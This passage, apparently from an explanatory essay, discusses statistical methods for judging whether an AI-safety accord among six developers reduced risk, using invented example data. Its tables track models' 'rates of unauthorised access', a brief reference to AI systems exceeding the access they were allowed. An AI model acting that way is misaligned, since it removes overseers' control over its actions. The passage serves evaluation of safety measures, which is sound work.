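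The worst case for the invented result is that all six signatories had the hidden trait and neither non-signatory did. The real grouping then becomes more likely than the others. Of the 27 alternatives, 12 replace one signatory with a non-signatory and 15 replace two. Each replacement makes a grouping less likely by a factor of Γ, so the highest possible p-value is:

highest p-value = Γ² ÷ (Γ² + 12Γ + 15)

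| Γ | Highest p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% |
| 1.25 | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 15.0% |

The p-value rises above 5% when Γ reaches about 1.26, which is roughly the difference between one company with a 75% chance of signing and another with a 70% chance. The real differences were surely bigger, given who wrote the text and who gathered support for it. So even the best result this study could produce would not be significant at the 5% level after allowing for mild selection.

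### How far the trends could differ

Rosenbaum's method concerns the odds of joining. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth instead limit how far the groups' trends may differ, using earlier differences as a yardstick. Tests of older models would supply those. Here are invented rates of unauthorised access, in per cent, for the best model each company had on sale at four dates:

| | December 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 | June 2027 |
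|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Non-signatories | 22.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 |
| Signatories' change minus non-signatories' change | | −1.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

The estimated effect is −4.5 points. But the groups' changes had already differed by 1.5 points in the first half of 2026, when there was no accord. If the underlying trends could have differed by that much again, in either direction, the effect lies between −6 and −3. The evaluator then allows larger multiples of the earlier difference:

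| Allowed difference in trends after signing | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| None | −4.5 |
| 1.5 points, as large as the earlier difference | −6.0 to −3.0 |
| 3 points, twice as large | −7.5 to −1.5 |
| 4.5 points, three times as large | −9.0 to 0 |

The conclusion that signing helped holds unless the trends differ by at least 4.5 points in half a year, three times the largest difference seen before. A longer study's conclusion would be easier to overturn, because a difference in trends can build up over time. If the estimate is still −4.5 in December 2027, after two half-years, a difference of 2.25 points in each half-year would explain it.

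Even three times the earlier difference may be too small a margin, because two earlier comparisons between eight companies are little evidence of how far AI developers' trends can diverge. The ranges also leave out chance variation. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers' trends diverged by at least 12 points before anyone could sign the EU Code. An evaluator who used that index and allowed for the same difference again would need an estimate of more than 12 points to rule out no effect.

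### Mixing the non-signatories

Evaluators who have few participants often use synthetic control. They compare each participant with a weighted average of several non-participants, choosing the weights so that the average matches the participant's outcomes before the programme. They then use the average's later outcomes to estimate what would have happened to the participant without the programme. In a well-known 2010 study, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller estimated how a tobacco-control law had affected smoking in California by comparing the state with a weighted average drawn from 38 others.

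With two non-signatories, the evaluator has only one weight to choose, because the other is whatever remains. Suppose that three early rounds of testing give these rates of unauthorised access (again invented):

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signatory | 15% | 12% | 13% |
| Non-signatory A | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| Non-signatory B | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Half A, half B | 15% | 14% | 12% |
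| Five-sixths A, one-sixth B | 11.7% | 12% | 10% |

Equal weights match the signatory's rate in the first round but not in the other two. Weights that fit the second round miss the first by more than 3 points. No weights could match a signatory with a rate of 6%, because any mix of A and B has a rate between theirs. Using only one early round would make it easy to fit the signatory in the table perfectly, but a match at one date is poor evidence that two companies were changing in the same way.

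Two non-participants are also too few for the usual check on the result. The evaluator treats each non-participant in turn as if it had joined, repeats the calculation, and sees whether the real participant's effect is unusually large. With one participant and two non-participants, there are only three results to rank, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/3.

Adding Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to the comparison would improve the fit by giving the evaluator more companies to weight. But these companies answer to different governments, and several publish their models' weights, so a closer fit would not necessarily be better evidence of what an American developer would otherwise have done.

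### What a lottery could decide

Nobody can now assign the accord's signatures at random, and no company has to join for a lottery to be useful. Many decisions about how to carry out the accord are still open. The text provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, but the companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards. They could agree at one of those meetings to draw lots for some of the decisions. Each draw would answer a different question:

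| What the draw decides | Comparison | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Which three signatories have a full audit in early 2027, and which three wait six months | Audited companies with those still waiting | Having an audit six months sooner, for a company that has signed |
| Which of a company's models its auditor examines first | Examined and unexamined models at the same company | Examining a model, apart from any benefit to the whole company |
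| Whether the auditor starts with cyber, biological or chemical risks | Safeguards in the area examined first with those in the other areas | Putting an area first in the audit |
| Which other developers receive an invitation to join first | Invited developers with those still waiting | Being invited, whether or not the developer accepts |

Drawing lots for the order of audits would be the easiest to explain to the public, but it still involves only six companies. There are 20 ways to choose three of them, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 5%. This is higher than the 3.6% for the comparison with Microsoft and Amazon, but the result would be much better evidence because the draw would make all 20 groupings equally likely. Companies waiting for their audits may learn from the early ones at their regular meetings, in which case the study would understate the benefit.

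Randomly choosing which models to examine first gets around the shortage of companies. If each of the six signatories has four models and its auditor examines two of them first, there are 6 possible choices at each company and 6⁶ = 46,656 across all six. Each company would have models in both groups, so its general carefulness could not bias the comparison. The main difficulty is that repairs to safeguards shared by several models would also protect the unexamined ones, so the method would work best for flaws in the models themselves.

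Auditors cannot examine every model at once, so some models will have to wait whether or not a lottery decides the order. To avoid leaving a dangerous model unexamined for longer, companies could exempt any model that seems unusually dangerous and examine it immediately, as long as they do so before the draw and leave it out of the comparison. Nobody should delay repairing a serious flaw for the sake of the study.

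Randomising invitations could eventually provide the largest sample. Zuckerberg described the accord as something "the whole industry could come to", and there are many more developers than the eight companies considered here. Suppose the organisers want to bring in 40 smaller developers but can help only 20 at a time. If they choose the first 20 at random and test all 40 developers' models a year later, they can estimate the effect of an invitation even if half of those invited decline. The estimate would apply to smaller developers, which may have more to learn from an auditor than Google or OpenAI does.
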